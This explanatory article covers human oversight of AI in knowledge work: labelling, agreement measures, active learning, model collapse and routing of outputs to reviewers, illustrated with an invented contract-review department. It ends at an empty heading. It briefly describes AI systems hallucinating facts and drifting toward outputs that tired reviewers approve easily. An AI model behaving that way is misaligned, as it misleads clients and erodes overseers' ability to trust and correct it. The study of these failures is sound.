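# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI in knowledge work, and the aim of full automation

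## What people do in the loop, and what full automation means

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person's label, correction or approval is a step in building or running an AI system. It is common in knowledge work, which produces information or judgement, in fields such as law, medicine, research, software and analysis. A radiologist marks scans used to train a model. A lawyer corrects a machine-written summary before the client sees it, or decides how confident a system must be before its answers go out without review. Full automation means that a process runs from input to result with no human step. Many organisations that employ people in these roles aim for full automation, partly because each correction can also be used to train the system.

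### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" comes from control systems. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating on or off, and measures again, all without a person taking part. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. The phrase has since developed in the traditions of aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

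In aviation, the concern is whether pilots stay attentive while the autopilot flies. Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* that designers must ask how far, if at all, the human should be part of the control loop. One of their cases is an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. While the crew was busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The pilots never noticed, although an altitude chime sounded in the cockpit. Automation researchers call people "out of the loop" when they are present and responsible but have lost track of what the machine is doing. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* reports an experiment with a navigation task in which people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide once the automation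 failed.

Writers on weapons care more about authority than attention. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and fires only on a human command, and an on-the-loop weapon as one that acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Here "out of the loop" means that the person is absent, which is the sense that matters for full automation. The two senses can overlap, because Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator's supervision was too limited to make a practical difference.

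In machine learning, the person's role is closer to a teacher's. One common arrangement is active learning, in which the training program picks the examples the model is least certain about and sends them to a person to label. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) arranges the human work by stage of the data pipeline, from preparation and annotation to training and inference (running the trained model on new input).

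Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with little direction, now takes on all three roles. Clicking "approve" is meant to prevent harm. It also authorises an action, and the developer may later use the click as training data.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the most usable test for whether a person is in the loop or on it. If the process stops without a result when the person does nothing, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the result goes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. Baum and Laux apply the test to two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At one, the computer acts if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. On that scale, this is one more small step,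 but for Baum and Laux it changes the kind of role the person has. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop, even if they give it mechanically. Someone who reads last week's log and orders retraining is on the loop, because last week's results have already taken effect.

Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation. Machine-learning engineers also count the people who label data beforehand as part of the loop. A description of knowledge work needs this broader definition because the same lawyer or doctor may well label the data and later oversee the system.

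DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase "human in the loop", objects that a person's position depends on how the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on which process is meant. The remedy is to name the process first. This applies to full automation too, since the claim that a system is fully automated is incomplete until somebody specifies the input it starts from and the result it produces. DiNapoli's other objection is harder to answer, because the word "loop" sets no minimum standard for the human part, and a person who approves work without checking it counts as in the loop just as much as one who reads it carefully.

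### An example: 10,000 contracts a month

An invented legal department makes these distinctions concrete. It processes 10,000 contracts a month with an AI system that reads each one, extracts the main terms and drafts a verdict on whether the department can accept it. Four numbers stay fixed:

- The AI is wrong on 4% of contracts, or 400 a month.
- A human check of one contract costs $15.
- An error that nobody catches costs $2,000 on average.
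- An attentive reviewer has a catch rate of 80%. The catch rate is the share of the wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects.

With no review, the 400 errors cost $800,000 a month. If reviewers check everything, their work costs $150,000 and they catch 320 errors. The 80 they miss cost another $160,000, for a total of $310,000. Review therefore saves $490,000 a month. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that fixing a caught error costs nothing extra, that reviewers never change a correct verdict to a wrong one, and that they are as alert on the ten-thousandth contract as on the first.

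If a lawyer must approve every verdict before it leaves the department, the lawyer is in the loop. If verdicts go out immediately while a lawyer watches a dashboard and can recall them, the lawyer is on the loop, and the path from contract to verdict is already fully automated. If there is no dashboard and no one watching, people are out of the loop.

### Four parts of integrity

The department needs more than a low error rate. It needs integrity, which means that a system's results are accurate, traceable to their grounds, fit for their purpose and corrected when wrong. A system can fail on any one of these while doing well on the others.

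The most visible accuracy failure is hallucination, which Mitchell and colleagues define as inaccurate or fabricated content that a system presents as fact. For example, the contract AI might report a 60-day notice period that isn't in the contract.

A result can also be right without anyone being able to show why. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the remedy as an auditable chain from the source data to the decision and its effects. This chain can break in everyday work, such as when staff copy AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. An engineering lead at a retail bank described this practice to Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*.

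Fitness for purpose is harder to test, because a test can contain the same mistake as the work it checks. A telecoms architect in the same interview study wanted one system to write code and a separate one to write its tests. Otherwise, he said, you test "what you implemented and not what you should". In the legal department, the equivalent is a flawless summary of payment terms when the department's main risk is in the liability clause.

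The last part is correction. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this safeguard can become a source of error. A tired reviewer approves a bad output, the developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, and the system drifts towards outputs that are easy to approve. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and do not measure how often it happens.

### How people train, test and use a model

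A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A team making one to read contracts would go through roughly these steps.

1. People collect past contracts and attach a label to each: an answer or rating from which the model can learn. The answers that the team treats as correct are the ground truth.
2. Developers split the examples into training, validation and test sets.
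3. A training program runs the model on the training set, measures the gap between its answers and the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It does this many times over.
4. Developers compare versions of the model on the validation set, change the settings and train again.
5. They run the chosen version on the test set, which has played no part in training or tuning. This gives an estimate of the error rate, such as the department's 4%.
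6. In use, the weights normally stay still. A new contract goes in and a verdict comes out, often with a confidence score. A rule compares the score with a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another. Routing is the practice of sending some outputs to a person in this way and letting the rest pass.
7. The world changes: suppliers adopt new templates, or a court reads an old clause differently. Such a change is called drift if it makes the model less accurate. To detect it, people check an audit sample, a random selection of outputs, and their corrections can go back to step 1 as new labels.

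Step 3 fits in one line, and the line helps to separate weights from settings:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of *L* at old *w*)

*w* stands for the weights and *L* for the average gap between the model's answers and the labels. The slope shows how *L* would change if each weight moved a little, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The program works out *w* from the data, but a person (or a search procedure that a person set up) chooses η before training starts. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and validation data as data used, among other things, to tune its "non-learnable parameters". Settings in the everyday sense also include choices made after training, such as the threshold in step 6 or the written instructions that accompany each contract.

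Large language models, which most such departments would now use, go through an extra first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The text itself supplies the answers, and human labels come in afterwards. Axios reports in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that people select, clean and label data, decide what the model should achieve, and score its answers. Developers often use the scores to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings, and then use its predictions to train the language model.

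People therefore act on the data (steps 1 and 7), the outputs (step 6) and the settings (steps 4 and 6). They hardly ever edit the weights by hand. The effect of a change depends on where they make it. When a lawyer corrects a verdict, the correction affects only that contract, but adding it to the training data slightly alters the verdicts of every later version of the model, for better or worse. Moving the threshold changes which of the 10,000 verdicts a person will see, without changing the verdicts themselves.

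### Scaffolding or a lasting part

The two views of where this human work is heading are both older than the current technology. Bainbridge (1983) opened *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, with both. She described the classic aim of automation as replacing human control, planning and problem solving with machines. She then quoted Bibby and colleagues' 1975 remark that even highly automated systems, such as electricity networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them.

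On the first view, human work is a temporary support for a process that will one day run alone. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues that people must be in the loop at the start, and that as confidence grows "we can incrementally release the human". Across their eighteen interviews, approval by a person was the near-universal default, but many interviewees expected a move towards people on the loop. The researchers picked senior practitioners for variety, so the interviews are better evidence of what such people expect than of what will happen. Axios suggested that the industry's promise to keep humans in the loop might be "just a placeholder". Mitchell and colleagues describe and reject the strongest version of this view, which holds that oversight becomes obsolete once training reliably makes systems do what people intend.

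On the other view, people are a lasting part of the system because its purposes change, its failures never fully stop, or the law requires someone to be accountable. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop beyond checking outputs to requirements, design, deployment and governance, with AI supporting human judgement throughout. An automotive architect in the Bosch interviews expected AI to take over much of the routine checking while people continued to define the product. Bosch and colleagues have moved away from the idea of a single path. Two of them had earlier published a five-level ladder of autonomy, but the group now holds that a higher level is not inherently better.

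People who think human work is lasting and people who think it is temporary can both accept that the $15 check on each contract will disappear and that an audit sample will outlive it by some years. They disagree about whether, after that, a person must still decide what counts as a wrong verdict and notice when that standard has changed.

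## Preparing and correcting training data

Before an AI system goes into use, people label the examples that will train and test it, and in doing so they decide much of what counts as a wrong verdict. A system trained on bad labels can learn the wrong thing, and a test with the same mistakes can hide the problem. Dataset builders have developed a fairly standard procedure to prevent this. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) compiled that procedure from textbooks and published projects, then checked how many projects followed it.

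### From labelling guide to test set

If the legal department wants to label 1,000 past contracts as "risky" or "not risky", it starts with a guide that lists the labels and explains how to choose between them. A guide for a simple task fits on the labeller's screen, but a guide for contracts has to be much longer. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a public collection of 510 contracts in which law students marked 41 kinds of clause, such as renewal terms and restrictions on assigning the contract to someone else. The students' guide was more than 100 pages long, and each student trained for 70 to 100 hours before starting.

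A pilot then tests the guide on a small batch. Klie and colleagues recommend that experts or project managers label a first batch of difficult cases, because a flaw found later may force everyone to start again. The ordinary labellers should try the guide next, because experts can fill its gaps from their own knowledge without noticing.

In the main round, two people label each contract without seeing each other's answers. They work in batches, and after each batch the project manager measures how often they agree. The manager can also mix in control contracts, whose correct labels are already known, to check each person's work.

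When the two labels differ, a senior lawyer can decide each case, which is slow but catches errors. With three or more labellers, a majority vote is cheaper, and statistical methods can estimate each person's reliability and give the better labellers more weight. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for finding useful clauses when drafting contracts, combines averaging with expert judgement. Two attorneys and a student rated how well each clause matched a query, on a scale of one to five stars. If their ratings were more than two stars apart, or they disagreed on whether the clause was relevant at all, a panel of three to six attorneys resolved the disagreement.

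Disputes also show where to revise the guide. The senior lawyer might find that most of the disputed contracts renew automatically unless the customer cancels, and that one labeller treats this as a risk while the other doesn't. The guide then needs a rule on renewal, and someone has to recheck the contracts labelled before the rule existed.

Finally, the department holds back a random part of the finished collection as the test set. These labels deserve the most care because each mistake in them directly affects the error rate that managers will rely on, whereas one wrong label among thousands in the training set has little effect.

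Many projects skip some of this. Among the papers with human labelling that Klie and colleagues examined, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training the labellers and 10% mentioned revising the guide or the set of labels. They rated quality control as subpar in 30% of the papers. One researcher made these ratings, and some projects may have done more than they reported.

Cost is an obvious reason to prepare data less carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues valued their collection at over $2 million, assuming four readings of every page at $500 an hour. That comes to about $3,900 per contract, compared with $15 for the department's check of a single AI verdict. But the labels were still useful four years later, when *ContractEval* (2025) used the same collection to test how well language models find risky clauses.

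### Measuring agreement

Imagine that the department's two labellers, A and B, produce these results on the 1,000 contracts:

| | B: risky | B: not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: risky | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: not risky | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 contracts, or 96%, mostly because risky contracts are rare. Someone who marked every contract "not risky" without opening it would agree with A on 950 of them, or 95%.

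Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.96, and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. Each labeller calls 5% of contracts risky. If both chose their 5% at random, they would both say "risky" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of contracts and both say "not risky" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

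κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095 ≈ 0.58

The person who never opened a contract would get a kappa of exactly 0.

Judging whether 0.58 is good enough is harder. On one common scale it counts as "moderate", while stricter writers want at least 0.8 for kappa or similar measures. Klie and colleagues warn that all such cut-offs are arbitrary. The raw counts may be more informative. Of the 70 contracts that at least one labeller called risky, both called only 30 risky. The precision of kappa also depends on sample size. By a standard approximation, a kappa of 0.58 from 1,000 contracts has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. From 100 contracts the margin would be about 0.40, so the true value could lie almost anywhere between slight and near-perfect agreement.

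The disputes also affect how the department should interpret its AI's error rate. The AI is wrong on 4% of contracts, and A and B also disagree on 4%. If the department treated A's labels as the ground truth, a model that copied B perfectly would have a 4% error rate, and nobody could tell from that whether A or B was right. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove that the labels are correct, since two people who follow the same bad rule always agree.

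### Choosing what to label

With limited money for labelling, it makes sense to spend it on the examples that will teach the model most, which is the aim of active learning. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling as the most common way to choose them. Its simplest version scores each item *x* by how unsure the model is of its label:

*u*(*x*) = 1 − *p*(most likely label for *x*)

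If the model gives a contract a 97% probability of being "not risky", the contract's uncertainty is 0.03. If the model gives the two labels probabilities of 55% and 45%, the uncertainty is 0.45, and the contract goes to a lawyer. After the lawyer labels a batch, the developers retrain the model, recalculate the scores and pick the next batch.

Entropy, a related measure, uses the probabilities of all the labels, which helps when there are more than two. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, combines these methods. The project chose its first batch for variety alone, which needs no trained model. Later batches mixed variety with uncertainty, and the project produced about 1,000 labelled items per language.

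Choosing contracts this way makes the labelled set unrepresentative. Suppose the contract AI has low confidence on 1,000 of the month's 10,000 contracts, and that half of its 400 errors are among them. Lawyers who label only those 1,000 contracts will find an error rate of 20%, five times the true rate of 4%. They will also miss the 200 errors that the AI made with high confidence, so their labels will not correct those errors.

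The department can correct the first problem statistically by giving every contract some known chance of selection and weighting each selected contract by the inverse of that chance, so that a contract with a 1 in 50 chance stands for 50 contracts. But a contract with a 1 in 1,000 chance then stands for 1,000, and a single unusual one can greatly change the whole estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) tested a compromise between uncertainty-based and purely random selection on three text-labelling tasks. The compromise was essentially never worse than either method alone, and sometimes much better than both. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard, which mixes 10% random sampling into the selection. Random picks can also reveal errors the model made with confidence. For the test set, it is safest to draw the whole sample at random before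 active learning begins.

A language model can also supply the labels, as a later section describes. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) warns that this can amplify the model's existing biases, because nothing in the process counteracts them.

### What wrong labels do

Even well-known test sets contain many labelling errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular collections of images, text and audio. They then showed flagged items to online workers, five per item, who confirmed about half as errors. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

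Correcting the labels did not change which models ranked highest, but it showed that larger models had learned the datasets' systematic mistakes. When Northcutt and colleagues scored the models against the corrected labels, larger models did worse than smaller ones on the mislabelled images. If the share of such images in ImageNet rose by just 6%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50. An organisation whose data has more label errors than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model by relying on an uncorrected test set.

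More thorough checks have since found more errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete human relabelling of the same ImageNet images and put the share of wrong labels at 11.1%. Guo then looked at the 1,892 images that all 66 models in one group got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image a designer of hard tests would be looking for.

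This matters because developers often build harder tests by keeping the items that current models fail, which collects label errors along with difficult cases. By Guo's figures, those 1,892 images are less than 4% of the collection but hold about a fifth of its wrong labels. A legal department that wants to find its own bad labels could start with the contracts where every version of its model disagrees with the label. However, Guo found no excess of errors in ImageNet-A, a hard test for which people picked out clear images after the models had failed them.

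Hiring experts does not remove the problem. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review the questions and answers, with AI models providing extra checks. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Their standard was strict, so a question that didn't pass unchanged did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Still, faulty questions and answers had lowered the models' scores. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer was faulty.

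*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in language-model tests to three recurring sources. Most often, the label came from an automatic rule that an answer could satisfy while missing the point of the question. Other errors came from older datasets that later builders copied without checking. The rest came from questions with no single best answer. Such questions may be harmless in training, where the noise averages out, but they are poor test questions.

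Researchers disagree about how much errors in training data harm a model. In one common method, a language model attempts a problem repeatedly and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches a stored one. Some researchers had reported that this works almost as well when all the stored answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind one such result and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, a model trained on wrong answers was 8–10% less accurate at mathematics than one trained on correct answers. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the model was about 1.5% less accurate.

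The mathematics results come from a single, fairly small model. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes, using a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and had to correct 372. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. For the contract AI, these results suggest that a few scattered label errors would do limited damage, but that a dataset with mostly wrong labels is worth repairing before anyone tries a more sophisticated training method.

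### From labels to rubrics

A label such as "risky", which suits a model that sorts contracts, is of little use in training a language model to write a page of advice. As models have been given longer tasks, experts have begun to supply other kinds of training and test material.

One kind of training data is the demonstration, an answer that an expert writes for the model to imitate. For example, a lawyer might draft the memo that the AI should have produced. Two excellent memos may have hardly a sentence in common. Klie and colleagues point out that quality control is harder for free text because agreement measures such as kappa don't normally apply to it.

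Rubrics avoid this problem by fixing the criteria for a good answer without fixing its wording. For a contract memo, a rubric might award ten points for noticing that the liability cap excludes data breaches and five for citing the clause, and deduct ten for any invented term. *PRBench* (2025) is a large public collection of such criteria for law and finance, curated by experts. Developers use rubrics to test models and have begun to use them as rewards in training.

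The most elaborate form is the graded task, in which the model has to produce a finished piece of work from a set of working files. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) contains 20 scenes from financial work, each with six tasks and a 100-point rubric written by two specialists. The rubrics also check for fabricated data and for decisions beyond the AI's professional role. Preparing the benchmark took about 1,200 person-hours, or ten hours per task.

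So far experts seem to write better rubrics than models do, though developers would like models to do this work too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that automated judges were about 27% more accurate when they used expert criteria instead of machine-written ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that its generated rubrics matched between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the test. The lowest figure is partly due to the expert rubrics for that test, which included many facts that the question hadn't asked for.

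Experts can evaluate more work by writing a rubric than by labeling examples one at a time. A lawyer's rubric for liability clauses can be used to grade every memo on the subject, whereas a label describes only one contract. But a mistake in the rubric can affect every grade. If the rubric leaves out data breaches, a model can get full marks on thousands of memos that ignore them.

### Training on machine-made data

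Human examples cost a lot and AI output costs almost nothing, which gives developers a reason to train new models on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this can cause model collapse, a loss of quality that builds up as each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

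The main cause is sampling. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates it with a fair die, which has roughly a one in six chance of showing no 2 in ten rolls. If none comes up, a die rebuilt to match those rolls can never land on 2. The same can happen with contracts. Suppose a dangerous indemnity clause appears in one contract in 1,000, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. The probability that a batch of 1,000 synthetic contracts contains no example of the clause is still (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only from a batch without the clause cannot recover it.

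Shumailov and colleagues retrained a small language model over several generations on text from its predecessors, and its quality declined. The decline was small when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that many experiments throw away the old data in every round, whereas real developers tend to add new data to what they have. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors increased from round to round when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

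They also proved this for a simple linear model. If new data replaces old, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, each round's output is a smaller share of the training data, and round *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded no matter how many rounds follow.

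This answers the most alarming version of the worry, but not all of it. The language models were tiny, and the "original" stories they were trained on had been generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses faded from the generated images. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on an accumulating mixture can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

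A year after working on the accumulation study, Schaeffer, with Kazdan and colleagues, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers (*Position*, 2025). They argued that the catastrophic scenarios mostly rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they regarded the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

That threat is serious in knowledge work, where the unusual case may be the most harmful one to miss. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays. For four generations, they trained each new model on real X-rays paired only with its predecessor's reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for patients who had a serious condition, rose from 13% to 40%. The average length of the reports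 barely changed, so a quick glance would not have revealed the decline.

Hospitals are unlikely to discard every human report, so this is a worst case and a poor forecast. The remedies He and colleagues tried are a more useful guide. Mixing real data back in reduced the damage, and selecting the better synthetic examples helped further. Producing more synthetic data did not by itself prevent the decline.

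A single round of synthetic data can even help. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third machine-rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same quality five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did notably worse on its own. Rephrased text still carries the content of human writing, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment doesn't show what would happen over many rounds.

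Filtering also helps because it brings in information that the model doesn't have. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which a person or a better model accepts or rejects each synthetic example, and the next model learns only from those that pass. They began with a model trained on 500 images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a filter, its images were sharper and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the model's images degraded badly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which filtered synthetic data outperformed the full human-written dataset in some settings.

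The filter also limits how far the system can improve. In the mathematical model that Yi and colleagues analysed, repeated training eventually pulls the system towards the verifier's own judgements. If those are slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

If the legal department trained a new model on a month of unchecked AI verdicts, 4% of the labels would be wrong. If reviewers with an 80% catch rate first threw out the errors they noticed, 80 of the remaining 9,680 labels would be wrong, or about 0.8%. But those 80 are the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and the new model would learn from them. If the same reviewers also label the test set, they will tend to miss the same kinds of errors there.

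### Signs of bad labelling

When a labelling guide is vague, disagreements cluster around particular labels or clause types. Two careful labellers may agree on nearly everything except renewal clauses, where each consistently applies a different rule. Measuring agreement separately for each label or clause type shows where these disagreements are. The remedy is to rewrite the guide, or to merge two labels if people cannot tell them apart.

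The signs of hurried labelling are more scattered. One labeller disagrees with everybody else, finishes contracts implausibly fast, or gets worse towards the end of the day. Control contracts can confirm that someone is hurrying, provided that enough of them are risky. Only one contract in 20 is risky in the department's sample, so a labeller who always clicks "not risky" would get about 19 out of 20 randomly chosen controls right.

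Labellers who paste in a chatbot's answers are harder to spot because they can make the usual measures look better. Two people who copy from the same chatbot will agree almost every time, including when it is wrong, and their kappa will approach 1. A sudden jump in agreement is therefore a warning sign, as are nearly identical explanations from different people. Control contracts help detect pasting if they include cases that common chatbots are known to get wrong. Pasting also weakens the main protection against model collapse, because the department will be storing machine output that it believes is human data.

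Experts sometimes disagree because a question has more than one defensible answer. Klie and colleagues note that low agreement need not mean poor labels, and that a majority vote can discard a valid minority view. They suggest publishing each person's labels alongside the final ones. Zhai and colleagues similarly kept their 689 uncertain questions in a separate group, with a note on the expertise each would need.

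Hendrycks and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by asking law students to find clauses without judging whether they were acceptable. The legal department could split its "risky" label in the same way. The contract shows whether liability is unlimited, but whether the company should accept unlimited liability depends on its business and appetite for risk. More labelling won't settle that question, so someone with the authority to set the policy has to decide.

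## Reviewing outputs before they are used

Once its AI is in use, the legal department has to decide which of the month's 10,000 verdicts a lawyer should read, and whether to read them before or after they take effect. It can have a lawyer approve every verdict, review only the doubtful ones, or check a random sample, or it can let the system run while someone watches and can interrupt it.

### Approve, route, sample or watch

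Having a person approve every output suits work in which one error can do irreversible harm or a professional must answer for each result, as with court filings. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because the penalties for filing invented citations outweigh the effort of checking. The weakness of this approach is that more output means more reading, usually without more reviewers to do it.

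Sending outputs with low confidence scores to human reviewers focuses their time where errors are most common, but it misses errors in outputs with high scores. Many organisations therefore add rules that apply regardless of the score, such as sending every contract above a certain value to a lawyer.

Reviewing a random sample catches few errors and serves mainly to estimate the error rate. But the department has to allow for the errors its reviewers miss. If the AI is wrong on 4% of contracts and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the sample, they will find an error rate of about 3.2%.

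Watching an AI system as it works suits long tasks with many small steps, most of them reversible. It offers little protection when a step takes effect before a person can react, such as sending an email to a client.

Different kinds of human review work well together. Carleton University's *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* describes organisations in which people decide the high-risk and low-confidence cases, take over exceptions and spot-check the rest.

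### Reading everything or reading the doubtful fifth

Suppose the 2,000 contracts with the lowest confidence scores contain 300 of the month's 400 errors. The table compares the options, assuming each check costs $15 and each uncaught error costs $2,000.

| Contracts read | Catch rate | Cost of reading | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | 0 | 400 | $800,000 |
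| 2,000 at random | 80% | $30,000 | 64 | 336 | $702,000 |
| 2,000 least certain | 80% | $30,000 | 240 | 160 | $350,000 |
| All 10,000 | 80% | $150,000 | 320 | 80 | $310,000 |
| All 10,000 | 75% | $150,000 | 300 | 100 | $350,000 |
| All 10,000 | 50% | $150,000 | 200 | 200 | $550,000 |

If reviewers are attentive, reading every contract is the cheapest option. Reading the other 8,000 costs $120,000 and catches 80 more errors, which would have cost $160,000.

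That $40,000 advantage disappears if the reviewers' attention slips. If *r* is the catch rate when they read everything, full reading beats routing only when

150,000 + 2,000 × 400 × (1 − *r*) < 350,000

which means that *r* must be above 75%. At 60%, full reading catches the same 240 errors as routing for five times the reading cost. At 50% it catches only 200.

Reviewers' catch rate is likely to fall somewhat where errors are rare. About one verdict in seven is wrong in the doubtful fifth of contracts, compared with one in 80 in the rest, where a reviewer can go through a whole day's pile without finding an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, cites research that found rare errors are disproportionately missed. Reviewers could read the doubtful contracts first. If they keep their 80% catch rate on those, the remaining 8,000 are worth reading as long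 as the catch rate there stays above 60%.

The case for routing also depends on how good the confidence scores are. If the scores were no better than chance, routing would do as badly as the random sample of 2,000. If they put more than 325 errors in the doubtful fifth, routing would be cheaper than full reading even with reviewers who never tire.

### Learning to defer

Routing by confidence is based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, not on whether the person who receives the case would do better. Learning to defer is a training method that takes both into account. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, contrasts it with "rejection learning", in which developers train the model in isolation to hold back uncertain answers. In learning to defer, they train the model to improve the result of the whole system, including the person.

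A simple version minimises the average of this quantity over past cases:

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss + *c*)

Here *s* is 0 if the model decides the case and 1 if it passes it to a person. A loss measures how bad a wrong answer is, and *c* is a penalty for using the person's time. The best rule is therefore to defer when the person's expected loss plus *c* is lower than the model's expected loss.

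Three contracts show the difference, leaving aside the cost of the lawyer's time:

- **A software licence.** The AI has a 70% chance of being right and the lawyer 95%, so the system should defer.
- **A commodity derivative.** The AI again has a 70% chance, but the lawyer rarely sees such contracts and has only 60%. The system should keep the case.
- **A renewal with an old supplier.** The AI has a 92% chance, but the lawyer has 99% because she remembers a side agreement that isn't in the file. The system should defer.

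Confidence-based routing would treat the licence and the derivative alike, and would probably let the renewal through without review. The renewal is also the hardest case for learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) points out that the expert may have information the model lacks, so the system has to learn when to defer without seeing the reason for deferring.

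That paper's method trains a classifier, which gives answers, together with a rejector, which decides when to defer. The switch *s* jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives training no useful slope to follow. The researchers therefore replace the formula with a smooth substitute, chosen so that minimising it with enough data leads to the same best rule.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the classifier should also become good at the cases people get wrong, even if this lowers its average accuracy. For example, if lawyers handle software licences well but make mistakes on derivatives, a contract AI with limited training data could concentrate on derivatives and leave the licences to them.

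All this requires a record of the lawyers' own verdicts on contracts whose correct answers are known, which adds to labelling costs. Charusaie and colleagues propose a form of active learning to keep that record small. The record also goes out of date. A rejector trained on last year's lawyers may misroute derivatives contracts after the department hires a specialist, and it will not account for a reviewer's fatigue by her two-hundredth contract. Researchers are still working on this problem, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

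### What a reviewer needs

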